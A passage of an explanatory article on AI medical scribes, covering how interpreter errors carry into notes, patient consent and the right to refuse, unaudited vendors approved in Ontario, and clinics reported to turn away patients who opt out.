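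A physician reviewing a note also cannot catch a mistake she has no way of recognising. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* reports a simulation with two products, in which 55% and 60% of an interpreter's errors ended up in the notes. For errors in translating what the patient said, the figures were 80% and 100%. A physician who doesn't speak the patient's language would probably make the same mistakes in her own note, so the problem lies in the interpretation, and scribes don't solve it.

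Some physicians try to prevent errors during the visit. Li repeats important details back to the patient, and Ogunyemi has heard of colleagues who spell out drug names or say both the brand and generic name. These habits take a few seconds and should help with misheard words, but they would do less to prevent a scribe from recording a physical examination that never happened.

### Consent and refusal

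Pettigrew and Longhurst, writing for the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives in December 2026, urge patients to refuse scribes. Besides their doubts about review, they argue that adoption serves commercial interests at the expense of privacy, that scribes could deepen inequality, and that saving time is not the same as improving access to care.

An AI scribe's note can contain errors even after review, but so can a note the physician writes. The accuracy argument for refusing a scribe is strongest where scribes do worst, such as in a noisy room or when several people are talking. The Australian comparison suggests that refusing one could lead to a less thorough note when the visit is quiet and the physician types while listening.

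A patient who does not trust an unaudited company with a recording of a medical visit has a good reason to refuse an AI scribe, even if the note would be perfect. Eleven of Ontario's 20 approved vendors submitted no independent security audit or certification, and Supply Ontario accepted their word that they kept data in Canada.

Ontario's health ministry says using a scribe is voluntary and requires the patient's consent. British Columbia's privacy commissioner wants that consent in writing, according to Policy Options (2026). Li tells patients that refusing will not affect their care, and he doesn't raise the subject with people in crisis.

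Consent to a scribe means little if patients who refuse have to find another doctor. A participant in the C.D. Howe Institute meeting said a physician had declined to see a patient who asked not to have a scribe. Digital Rights Watch, an Australian campaign group, reports that clinics there have also withdrawn care from patients who refused.

Saving time is a poor reason to turn away patients who opt out of the AI scribe. Ogunyemi estimates that about one in 20 patients at his clinic does so. If the scribe saves roughly 140 seconds per visit, as in the Toronto study, a physician who sees 25 patients a day would lose about three minutes.

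Patients who accept a scribe can ask to check their notes, as McGill University suggests. Policy Options asks whether this makes them partly responsible for accuracy. Patients are well placed to notice a wrong country of birth, a drug they have never taken or an examination that never happened. They are less likely to know that a diagnosis is missing from the assessment, and some will not be able to read the note.
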